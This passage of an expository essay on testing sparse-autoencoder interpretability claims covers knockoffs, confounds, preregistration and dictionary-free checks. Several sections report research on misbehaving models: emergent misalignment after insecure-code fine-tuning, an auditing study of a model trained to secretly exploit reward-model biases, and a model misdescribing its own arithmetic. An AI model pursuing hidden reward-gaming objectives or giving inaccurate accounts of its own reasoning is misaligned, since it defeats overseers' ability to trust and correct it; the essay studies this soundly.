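The 20 labels recovered about half of what the hand-coding added. Some were new, such as blaming President Biden by a nickname or complaining about government "giveaways". The latents predicted better than their labels, so the labels missed some of what the latents detected, and a held-out test of the labels does not test that part.

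### Knockoffs

Researchers who want to make claims about latents themselves can control for selection without setting data aside. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies a statistical method called Model-X knockoffs, which creates an artificial copy, or knockoff, of every latent with the same pattern of correlations with the other latents. The method creates the knockoffs without using the outcome, so they contain no information about it that the real latents lack.

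A regression then predicts the outcome from the latents and their knockoffs together. Let $\beta_j$ be the coefficient of latent $j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ that of its knockoff. The statistic for each latent is

$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

A latent that really helps to predict the outcome should usually beat its knockoff and get a large positive $W_j$. If a latent adds nothing, it is equally likely to win or lose. The number of large negative values is therefore an estimate of how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. The method selects every latent with $W_j$ of at least $\tau$, the smallest threshold $t$ for which

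$$\frac{1+\text{number of }W_j\leq -t}{\text{number of }W_j\geq t}\leq q$$

Here $q$ is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept, meaning the average share of selected latents that have no real connection with the outcome. Controlling this rate is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false discovery.

Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative, and a published dictionary of 32,768 latents for the small language model Pythia 70M. With $q$ set to 10%, the method selected 129 of the 512 latents examined. By the formula, at most 11 latents can have scored below their knockoffs by at least the margin required for selection.

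The guarantee depends on whether the knockoffs are realistic. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution with the same estimated correlations as the latents. But latents are never negative and are often exactly zero, which a normal distribution cannot reproduce. A latent and its knockoff are therefore not interchangeable, so a useless latent may not have an equal chance of winning or losing. Enkhbayar mentions this approximation in the abstract but claims in the introduction to make no assumption of normality.

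The method also examined only the most active latents, less than 2% of the dictionary, so it could have missed a rare but informative one. The paper concludes that the other 75% of the 512 latents carry no relevant signal, but its test does not show this. The test measures whether a latent adds information beyond what all the others provide, so if two latents respond to the same angry phrases, each may seem unnecessary because of the other. The reported accuracy of 77.4% was also measured on the training data.

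Even with perfect knockoffs, the selected latents would be "real" only in the sense that they help predict whether a review is positive; the network might not use them.

### Errors that new data repeat

Testing a finding on new data helps rule out chance associations, which usually don't recur, but it doesn't help with an error that has a stable cause. In the HypotheSAEs results, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was the strongest sign that a speaker was a Republican. The speeches came from 2005–07, when Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, and members of the majority handle much of the procedural business. The phrase may therefore indicate being in the majority rather than being a Republican. Speeches held out from the same two years would show the same association.

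Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, address errors of this kind. They cite a finding that talk of national parks predicts a politician's party, because some states have much more public land than others. Suppose Republicans give 80% of western speeches and 40% of eastern ones, and both parties mention parks in 20% of their western speeches and 2% of their eastern ones. With 1,000 speeches from each region, Republicans give 168 of the 220 speeches that mention parks, or 76%, but only 58% of the rest. The gap is large and would appear in any new sample, although the parties do not differ within either region.

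Their main method changes how HypotheSAEs selects latents. A researcher first names the variables that might mislead, such as the region. The method then subtracts each region's average from every latent's activation and from the outcome, so that only differences within regions remain. It also gives small groups more weight so that larger ones don't dominate the result. A second method looks for latents whose effect depends on the group. This is necessary when an effect reverses between groups, because the opposite effects can cancel out in the average. For example, a topic might be typical of one party before 2011 and of the other afterwards.

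Xu and colleagues tested the methods on collections of bills in which they had planted differences. When the relevant topics made up a small part of one collection, the main method's hypotheses matched the planted differences with an F1 score of 0.53. The score was 0.23 for the ordinary selection and 0.68 when a language model saw examples of the correct contrast. Only the second method worked when the effect reversed. In evaluations with congressional speeches and mathematics lesson transcripts, experts also found the new hypotheses more useful than those that only the ordinary method produced.

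The researcher still has to think of the misleading variable, and the data have to allow the comparison. New data can reveal an error only if they differ from the old data in the relevant way. In 2005–07 every Republican belonged to the majority party, so a comparison of speakers within the majority would include no Democrats. To find out whether "unanimous consent" indicates party or majority status, the researcher would need speeches from a Congress with a Democratic majority.

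An error in the dictionary is even more persistent, because researchers normally use the same dictionary on the new texts. The "starts with S" latent that does not activate on "short" will not activate on that word in any new text either. If researchers tested whether the latent responds differently to "short" than to other words starting with S, the result would become more significant with each added text, and correcting for multiple tests would not help. Someone could select the latent on one half of the data, confirm its behaviour on the other half and still be wrong about how the network represents the first letter.

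### Preregistration

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the results. De Groot was probably among the first psychologists to recommend this. The practice became common in psychology after about 2010, when many published findings failed to replicate. One suspected cause of these failures was HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"), in which researchers present a hypothesis suggested by the data as if they had set out to test it.

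Nosek and colleagues made the best-known case for the practice in *The Preregistration Revolution* (2018). They argue that even honest people easily mistake an explanation invented afterwards for a prediction, because hindsight makes results seem obvious. A dated plan lets researchers and their readers tell the two apart.

Szollosi and colleagues (2020) replied that preregistration is a poor sign of good science. Researchers can preregister a guess that follows from no theory, and they will learn little if it succeeds. Devezer and colleagues (2021) argued on formal grounds that preregistration is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid statistical inference. A preregistered analysis can rest on false assumptions, and an analysis that was not preregistered can sometimes be valid because its calculation accounts for how the data were used, as knockoffs do when their assumptions hold.

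Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, point out that researchers who have publicly committed to a prediction may be biased towards confirming it, and that unplanned tests make it easier to compare explanations. The warning about bias is reasonable, but it doesn't change the calculation for 16,384 latents. Readers can't tell how impressive the best latent is unless they know how many the researcher looked at.

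Some studies of sparse dictionaries have been preregistered. Zhang and colleagues, for example, studied when a single "fruit" feature replaces separate features for apples, bananas and pears. The measure that gave their predicted result was not the one they had preregistered. Because they had recorded their original plan, readers can see that this measure was chosen later and give its result less weight.

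A useful plan for testing a latent would specify the dictionary and its seed, the exact wording of the label, the texts, and the score that would count as failure. This would prevent a researcher from changing "starts with S" to "starts with S, except for *short*" after a bad result. But it would not make the test independent of the dictionary. If the plan was to score the label only on texts where the latent is active, the researcher could follow it exactly and never discover that the latent is inactive on *short*.

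### Exploratory experiments

The debate about preregistration tends to treat exploration as a source of hypotheses for later tests. In 1997 the historians and philosophers of science Friedrich Steinle and Richard Burian independently described "exploratory experiments", which can do more than supply hypotheses. According to Feest and Devezer, Steinle meant experiments in which scientists systematically vary the conditions to find regularities, often before they have suitable concepts to describe what they find.

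Charles Dufay's work on electricity in the 1730s is one of Steinle's cases. A rubbed glass tube repelled a piece of gold leaf that had touched it. Dufay expected rubbed resin to repel the leaf too, but it attracted it. He tried many other materials and found that they fell into two groups, so he proposed two kinds of electricity, one like glass's and one like resin's. Before this work, nobody could have preregistered a test of whether amber had the resinous kind, because the concept did not exist.

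Laura Franklin extended the idea in 2005 to instruments that measure thousands of things at once, such as those that record the activity of many genes. Scientists can use them to survey a whole system without a specific theory about which parts matter. A sparse dictionary is a similar instrument, although it measures only what its ontology can express. Later writers have questioned whether exploration is ever free of theory. Feest and Devezer compare exploration to an Arctic expedition, which needs a plan and reliable equipment, and argue that researchers should state their assumptions and search the whole area systematically.

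Browsing the latents with the best labels doesn't meet this standard. It covers only the part of the dictionary that people find easy to describe, and a researcher can do it without asking how the dictionary was made. Feest and Devezer raise a related problem about reusing experimental data, which depend on the hypothesis the experiment was meant to test. If that hypothesis was poor, the data may be irrelevant, however carefully someone explores them.

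The discovery of absorption is closer to what Steinle described, because Chanin and colleagues systematically varied the letters, the dictionaries and the simulated data, and developed a new concept as a result.

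## Testing a dictionary's hypotheses by other means

Researchers can't correct a dictionary's mistake by reading new texts through the same dictionary, so they also need tests that don't use it. A test is dictionary-free if a researcher can state its variables, interventions and scoring without mentioning any latent. These tests have their own assumptions. Some have only confirmed an effect that a dictionary suggested, while others have changed researchers' description of what the network does.

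### Restating a hypothesis without latents

Suppose a researcher has a latent labelled "starts with S" and wants to know whether the network represents first letters. To test this without relying on the dictionary, the researcher needs a variable that anyone can read off the text, such as whether a word begins with S. The researcher also needs a change that can be described with that variable, such as replacing "short" with "small", which keeps the first letter, or with "tall", which changes it. The test then needs a score from outside the dictionary, such as the probability the network gives to the letter S when prompted for the word's first letter. If the network uses the first letter, this probability should stay high for "small" and fall for "tall".

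A good result supports the claim that the network uses first letters, but it doesn't show whether this latent is the unit the network uses. The researcher can test the latent itself by checking, word by word, whether its activity matches the first letter. Chanin and colleagues found the exception for "short" this way.

Some hypotheses are hard to restate because nobody has a word for the category. A researcher could show people texts that activate the latent, ask them which new texts belong to the same category, and use their decisions as the variable. If neither people nor a language model can learn to sort the texts, every test of the hypothesis has to use the latent.

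### Sources of evidence and what they assume

Testing predictions about behaviour on new inputs requires the fewest assumptions, since the researcher only has to read the output. But different mechanisms can produce the same output. For example, a network that has memorised every sum of two-digit numbers and one that calculates them will both complete "36+59=" with 95.

To look inside without a dictionary, researchers often use labelled data. They can train a probe, or simply subtract the average activation of texts without a property from the average activation of texts with it:

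$$\mathbf{v}=\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{with}}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{without}}$$

This mean difference isolates the property only if the property lies along a direction and the two sets of texts differ in nothing else. Suppose honesty adds a direction $\mathbf{h}$ to the activation and formality adds a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{f}$. If 80% of the honest texts are formal but only 20% of the dishonest ones are, the mean difference is $\mathbf{h}+0.6\,\mathbf{f}$, and steering with it will make replies more formal as well as more honest. The second term disappears if both sets have the same share of formal texts. But balancing the sets cannot remove the dependence on the experimenter's concepts, because someone has to decide which texts count as honest.

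Researchers can also plant a mechanism in a network through training, then check whether a method finds it. Because they know the right answer, they can count the method's mistakes. The result applies to other networks only if planted mechanisms resemble those that arise in ordinary training, which nobody can check in advance.

A hypothesis can also be tested with a different decomposition of the same activations, such as principal components, waves of different periods or a fitted curve. As with Hacking's two microscopes, the value of this test depends on how much the method's assumptions differ from the dictionary's. For example, two SAEs might both divide a circle of weekdays into arcs, while a method designed to detect circles could contradict both.

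### Dictionaries made from labels

An early attempt to check SAEs this way combined labelled data with a mechanism that other researchers had already found without a dictionary. GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced this to attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Some heads detect which name occurs twice and its position, and others then copy the remaining name to the output.

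In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) described each prompt by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name and which comes first. They used these labels to compute a "supervised dictionary" with directions for the attributes' values. They checked that it reconstructed the activations well enough for the task, then used it as a standard for SAEs.

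In one test, they edited an activation to make the model behave as if the prompt contained a different name. They searched for the smallest set of latents to remove and add, then compared the edit's effect with that of inserting the activation from a real prompt with that name. The search used no labels and could choose different latents for each prompt. The test therefore didn't penalize an SAE for dividing up the names in an unfamiliar way, as long as changing a few latents was enough.

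The SAEs contained interpretable latents for the task, but they controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary did. An SAE trained on prompts from the task needed fewer changes than one trained on general web text. Makelov and colleagues also found that an SAE tended to learn only the stronger of two attributes, even when the difference was slight, and that it could split an attribute with two values into many latents with no clear meaning. Both problems also appeared in simple artificial models.

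An SAE's latents can't show that it has left out an attribute the network uses, so the labels were essential here. However, the supervised dictionary also represents an activation as a sum of directions, so it could not have shown that this form is wrong. Makelov and colleagues concede that their evaluation might miss useful dictionaries that don't fit a "human-chosen ontology".

### Addition

Two-digit addition is a good case for comparing descriptions, because everyone agrees on the inputs and the right answers. Researchers at Anthropic studied it in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder and an attribution graph. To label the latents, they plotted which of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 activated each one.

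For "36+59=", the graph contained two main paths. On one, latents for numbers of roughly the right size led to a latent for "the sum is near 92". On the other, latents for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" led to a latent for that pair of digits, and from there to "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths gave 95. When asked how it found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which does not match the graph.

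The Anthropic researchers tested this account by reversing the sign of groups of latents. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the path for the size of the sum stayed mostly intact and the answer became 98. When they suppressed "ends in 9", the answer became 91. These results support two partly separate paths better than they support the idea that the model added the remaining digit to itself. Adding 9 to 9 could explain the final 8 in the first answer, but adding 6 to 6 would give a final 2 in the second, not a 1.

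The latent for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year, 1995. Replacing the latent with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Anyone can check the observation that the model adds in such places by reading the text, but the intervention again used the latents.

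Part of this account follows from the form of a latent. Before the threshold, the input to a latent is a sum of a contribution $u(a)$ from the first number and a contribution $w(b)$ from the second. It follows that

$$[u(1)+w(4)]+[u(2)+w(3)]=[u(1)+w(3)]+[u(2)+w(4)]$$

When each digit contributes separately to a latent's input, the inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4. If a latent with a threshold of zero is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, that total is positive, so the latent must also be active on 1+3 or 2+4. No latent can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and the dictionary needs an intermediate step, such as latents for pairs of digits. The same restriction applies to the network's own neurons, so the network probably needs an intermediate step too, but it need not use the same pairs.

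Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different description without using latents. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the same 10,000 sums. They began with how GPT-J represents single numbers, and found that the activations change partly in a straight line as the number grows and partly in repeating cycles. They combined the two in a generalised helix:

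$$\mathbf{x}(a)\approx \mathbf{C}\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\mathsf T}$$

The periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix $\mathbf{C}$ maps these nine quantities into the activation space. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in the data, but Kantamneni and Tegmark chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10, so the description also reflects their own expectations.

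In their account, the model adds numbers by adding angles, as one adds hours on a clock. To add 36 and 59, for example, it uses a circle with period 10, where each step is 36 degrees. Numbers ending in 6 are at 216 degrees and numbers ending in 9 are at 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, where numbers ending in 5 are. On the circle with period 100, each step is only 3.6 degrees, so a little noise makes the answer uncertain by a few units. If this circle only narrows the sum to between 91 and 99, the circle with period 10 shows that it is 95.

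To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran it on one sum, such as 12+59, and replaced the activation for 12 with the value that the fitted helix gives for 36. They then measured how much this raised the model's score for 95. They compared the helix with the real activation for 36 and with the same number of principal components, and repeated the comparison on other tasks. These are the effects at the best layer for each method:

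| Task | Real activation | Helix | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| $a\times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real activation, while a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal relevance. On the last three tasks, the helix did worse than principal components, so the test could produce evidence against it. The representation of numbers probably has further structure that the model uses for these tasks.

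The two accounts seem to conflict, since one describes a table of digit pairs and the other a rotation. The difference between the models does not explain the conflict, because Nikankin and colleagues examined neurons in some of the same models as Kantamneni and Tegmark and concluded that these models use a collection of rough rules, much like those in the Haiku graph.

However, a unit that reads only the circles can behave exactly like an entry in a table. Consider a unit with the following input:

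$$\cos\left(36^\circ(a-6)\right)+\cos\left(36^\circ(b-9)\right)-1.9$$

If $a$ ends in 6 and $b$ ends in 9, both cosines are 1 and the input is 0.1. If one digit is off by one, its cosine is about 0.81 and the input is about −0.09. The unit is therefore active only for this pair of digits, and someone who plotted its activity would label it "6 plus 9". A hundred such units, each writing the answer's position on the circle, would carry out the rotation for the last digit.

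This would also fill a gap in the helix account. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that certain layers of GPT-J turn the helices for $a$ and $b$ into a helix for $a+b$, but could not determine how. They suspect the model uses an identity such as $\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$. They also modelled the inputs to about 4,600 important neurons as sums of a linear part and cosines like those above. Replacing the real inputs with these fits preserved roughly 75% of the performance. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a split similar to the one between Haiku's low-precision and last-digit paths, with low-frequency waves for the approximate size and high-frequency waves for properties such as evenness.

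So the two accounts largely seem to describe the same kind of mechanism, though some differences remain. Haiku has latents for sums that start with 9 or 95, which are awkward to express as waves, and the helix does not reproduce the whole effect of the real activation. The pattern of errors might help distinguish the accounts. One bad entry in a table could make a model fail often on numbers ending in 6 and 9 but not on other pairs, whereas noise in a rotation should affect all pairs more evenly.

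The helix experiments did not rely on the dictionary, and they could have shown that cycles have no effect on addition. But they used other models, so they could not have refuted a claim about Haiku. They give a more compact description of what the latents may be doing in Haiku, and a reason not to treat each digit pair as a separate fact the network has learned.

### Counting characters in a line

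*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports a twisting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, found in a study of line breaks. Many documents have lines of a fixed maximum width, and the model learns to break them in the right place although it never sees the page. In one prompt the width was 50 characters and the current line had 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model started a new line.

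The first analysis used a dictionary of 10 million latents. Ten of them depended on the number of characters so far in the line. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and so on. Someone reading only the labels of these ten latents would conclude that the model sorts lines into ten overlapping classes of length.

Usually two neighbouring latents were active at once, one rising as the other fell, which suggested that they were marking positions along a curve. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, counted the characters directly, and averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variation among the 150 averages, which formed a continuous, twisting curve. The ten latents reproduced this curve well, with slight kinks near their own directions.

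If the model sorted lines into ten classes, the averages might instead have gathered in ten clusters. The dictionary had no influence on where the averages fell, because the experimenters took the counts from the text.

They then tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" prompt, they replaced the average for a count of 42 with the average for another count $c$:

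$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{patched}}=\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{42}+\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$$

They did this at the last token in three neighbouring layers and adjusted the token before it to match. Changing only the six-dimensional part changed whether the model broke the line.

A linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which could have wrongly suggested that the model stores the count along a straight line. A curve can twist and still advance steadily in one direction, as a spiral staircase does, and the probe measures only the height. Although the probe was independent of the dictionary, it missed the curve's shape because it was limited to a single direction.

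The model has a similar curve for the width of the document's lines. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate one curve against the other, so that each count lines up with a width slightly larger than itself. The match is strongest when the line is almost full, whatever the width. The curved shape makes this peak possible. If both quantities lay on straight lines, the head could only multiply one by the other, and the product would grow steadily.

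A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads whose peaks lie at different distances from the end of the line. The number of characters remaining and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, and a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, a boundary the experimenters derived from the averages predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

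The latents break the same comparison into many separate links, such as one from "the previous line had 40 to 60 characters" to "this line is nearly full". Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of one object, and call the extra pieces a "complexity tax". That view is fair for reconstruction, but the curve is the better explanation because one rotation covers all widths. The further tests therefore changed the finding here from ten units to positions on a scale.

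The case also supports using dictionaries for discovery. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching without the graph, partly to test whether the latents were useful, and made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They learned from the latents which quantities to look for.

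T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applied the same set-up to openly available models. It found SAE latents with similar hill-shaped responses to position in the line, but automatic labels often missed their role in counting. This is probably because a labeller looks for a shared topic or word, and passages that are 50 characters into a line may share neither. A researcher who searched the labels for "counting" could have missed the whole mechanism.

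### Persona latents

Researchers could check the curve by counting characters, but they have no comparable scale for malice. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

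In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used an SAE to look for the cause. They compared the latents' activity before and after such fine-tuning and selected those that had become more active. The latent with the greatest influence on misalignment was most active on passages that quote morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" latent. This suggested that the fine-tuning had strengthened a type of character the model had already learned from its training texts.

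When the researchers increased the latent in the original model, its answers became malicious, and when they reduced it in the misaligned models, the answers improved. They judged the answers from the text, so the result could have contradicted their hypothesis, but the intervention still used the latent's direction. The experiment confirmed that the direction affects misalignment without showing that "persona" is the right description. A direction for harmful content in general, whoever is speaking, might have had the same effect.

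Some evidence for the label came from outside the dictionary. Misaligned reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, sometimes referred to taking on a "bad boy" persona. This fits the hypothesis, although a model's account of its own method can be wrong, as in the addition case. The OpenAI researchers also found that further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour, but such training could reverse either a persona or a general tendency to produce harmful content.

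In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found a similar direction in a different family of models without using a dictionary. They took the difference between the mean activations for aligned and misaligned answers in a fine-tuned Qwen model. Removing the resulting direction also reduced misalignment in versions trained on other harmful data, which supports the claim that one direction has a broad influence on the behaviour. But the researchers had supplied the category "misaligned" themselves, and they could not have learned from the mean difference that the direction had anything to do with fictional villains.

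The dictionary therefore added the link to characters, which is also the part of the finding with the weakest independent support. One could test this link by fine-tuning one copy of a model on the speech of villains and another on equally harmful text without a speaker. If the label is right, the first copy should respond more maliciously to unrelated questions than the second. So far, the tests have confirmed the effect but have neither confirmed nor revised the description drawn from the dictionary.

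### An audit with a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Sam Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, so that they knew the right answer, and asked other researchers to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues trained the model on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited others that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

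Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three of them found the objective. These three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The successful teams' methods included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

Latents gave a useful lead. For example, when the model added chocolate to an unsuitable recipe, an investigator could look up the active latents and find that they also responded to the documents about reward models. But a semantic search, which uses an embedding model to find texts similar in meaning to a query, returned the same documents. In a later comparison of methods, this search was a good baseline for the SAE.

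The audit tested whether the teams could correctly identify the model's aim. The dictionary could easily have failed this test, since its latents might have led the teams to a false objective. But a latent that responded to reward models and two unrelated topics could still have led them to the right documents, so their success was no evidence that the latent was one of the network's own units. The audit also didn't change the description of anything inside the network.

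The experiment also depended on documents that explicitly described the biases. An objective that arose by accident in ordinary training might have no such documents. Semantic search would then find much less, and so would someone who interprets latents by reading the training texts that activate them. Latents might still have an advantage in that case, but the audit could not show it.

### Fifteen dictionaries and one causal test

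Most of these studies relied on one dictionary or a few. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) ran the same causal test on 15 dictionaries. The model, AION-1, estimates properties of galaxies such as brightness and distance. Besides the image, it can take a mask that marks the objects the survey's software detected. When Kendiukhov moved the mask by 25 pixels and left the image unchanged, the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness in green light fell by a median of 79%.

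The test was to repair this error from inside. With the misplaced mask as input, Kendiukhov added a vector to the activations at one layer and measured the recovery:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{y_{\text{steered}}-y_{\text{misplaced}}}{y_{\text{correct}}-y_{\text{misplaced}}}$$

Here $y$ is the estimated brightness. Recovery is 0 if the vector does nothing and 1 if it restores the estimate to its value with the correct mask. Kendiukhov gave all vectors the same length, fixed in advance. This matters because larger vectors raised the estimate regardless of direction, and a random one could reach 48% recovery.

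For each dictionary, the vector came from the latents that were much more active with the correct mask than with the misplaced one. Going by their activity, these latents seemed to represent the presence of an object. The dictionaries had 2,048, 8,192 or 32,768 latents, with 16, 32 or 64 active at a time, and Kendiukhov trained two extra copies of one design at each size from different random seeds. The results were as follows:

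| Source of the vector | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 13.4% |
| 15 dictionaries, lowest to highest | 26.0–74.7% |
| 15 dictionaries, median | 52.2% |
| Mean difference | 64.3% |
| Principal components | 68.1–73.4% |

Every dictionary did better than the random direction, so the selected latents carried information about the mask. But 13 of the 15 did worse than the mean difference, which takes one subtraction to compute. Only one dictionary did better than principal components with the same number of active parts. It was the best of 15, and luck contributed to its result, so a repeat would probably give a lower figure.

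Three dictionaries with 2,048 latents, identical except for the random seed, recovered 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. This range of 18.4 points is larger than the gap of about 12 points between the median dictionary and the mean difference. Someone who trained only one of the three could have concluded that SAEs nearly match the mean difference or that they are far behind it, depending on the seed. The same doubt applies to other steering results that come from a single dictionary.

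Reconstruction accuracy did not predict which dictionary would steer best. The most accurate one left only 2.3% of the variance unexplained and recovered 53.5%. The one that steered best left 6.7% unexplained, and only 10.5% of its latents were ever active. The loss rewards reconstructing the whole activation, and the mask's effect may be a small part of that.

The comparison does favour the mean difference in one respect, because Kendiukhov calculated it from pairs of activations that differed only in the position of the mask. It is therefore the average change that the steering was supposed to undo. The task also involves a known concept, and Peng and colleagues would not expect an SAE to win on such a task. The result comes from a preprint by one independent researcher, who studied one model and intervened at a single layer. It shows that a latent can look like the right variable, pass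 a comparison with random directions, and still be a poor guide to controlling the network, but it does not show that dictionaries are poor at suggesting hypotheses.

The best description of the mechanism came from editing the masks, without using any latents. The estimate correlated more strongly with whether the mask covered the centre of the image (0.47) than with the amount of light inside the mask (0.30), which counts against the hypothesis that the model adds up the enclosed light. Shrinking the mask by 5 pixels made the estimate collapse, but enlarging it by 10 pixels hardly changed it.

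Kendiukhov then used real images of overlapping galaxies to compare a mask of the central galaxy alone with one that included its neighbours. If the model added up the enclosed light, its estimate should have risen by about as much as the light did. Across 322 strongly overlapping systems, the estimate did not rise at all. The model seems to use the mask to determine whether there is an object at the centre. This suggested leaving the mask out, which removed the error without measurably reducing accuracy.
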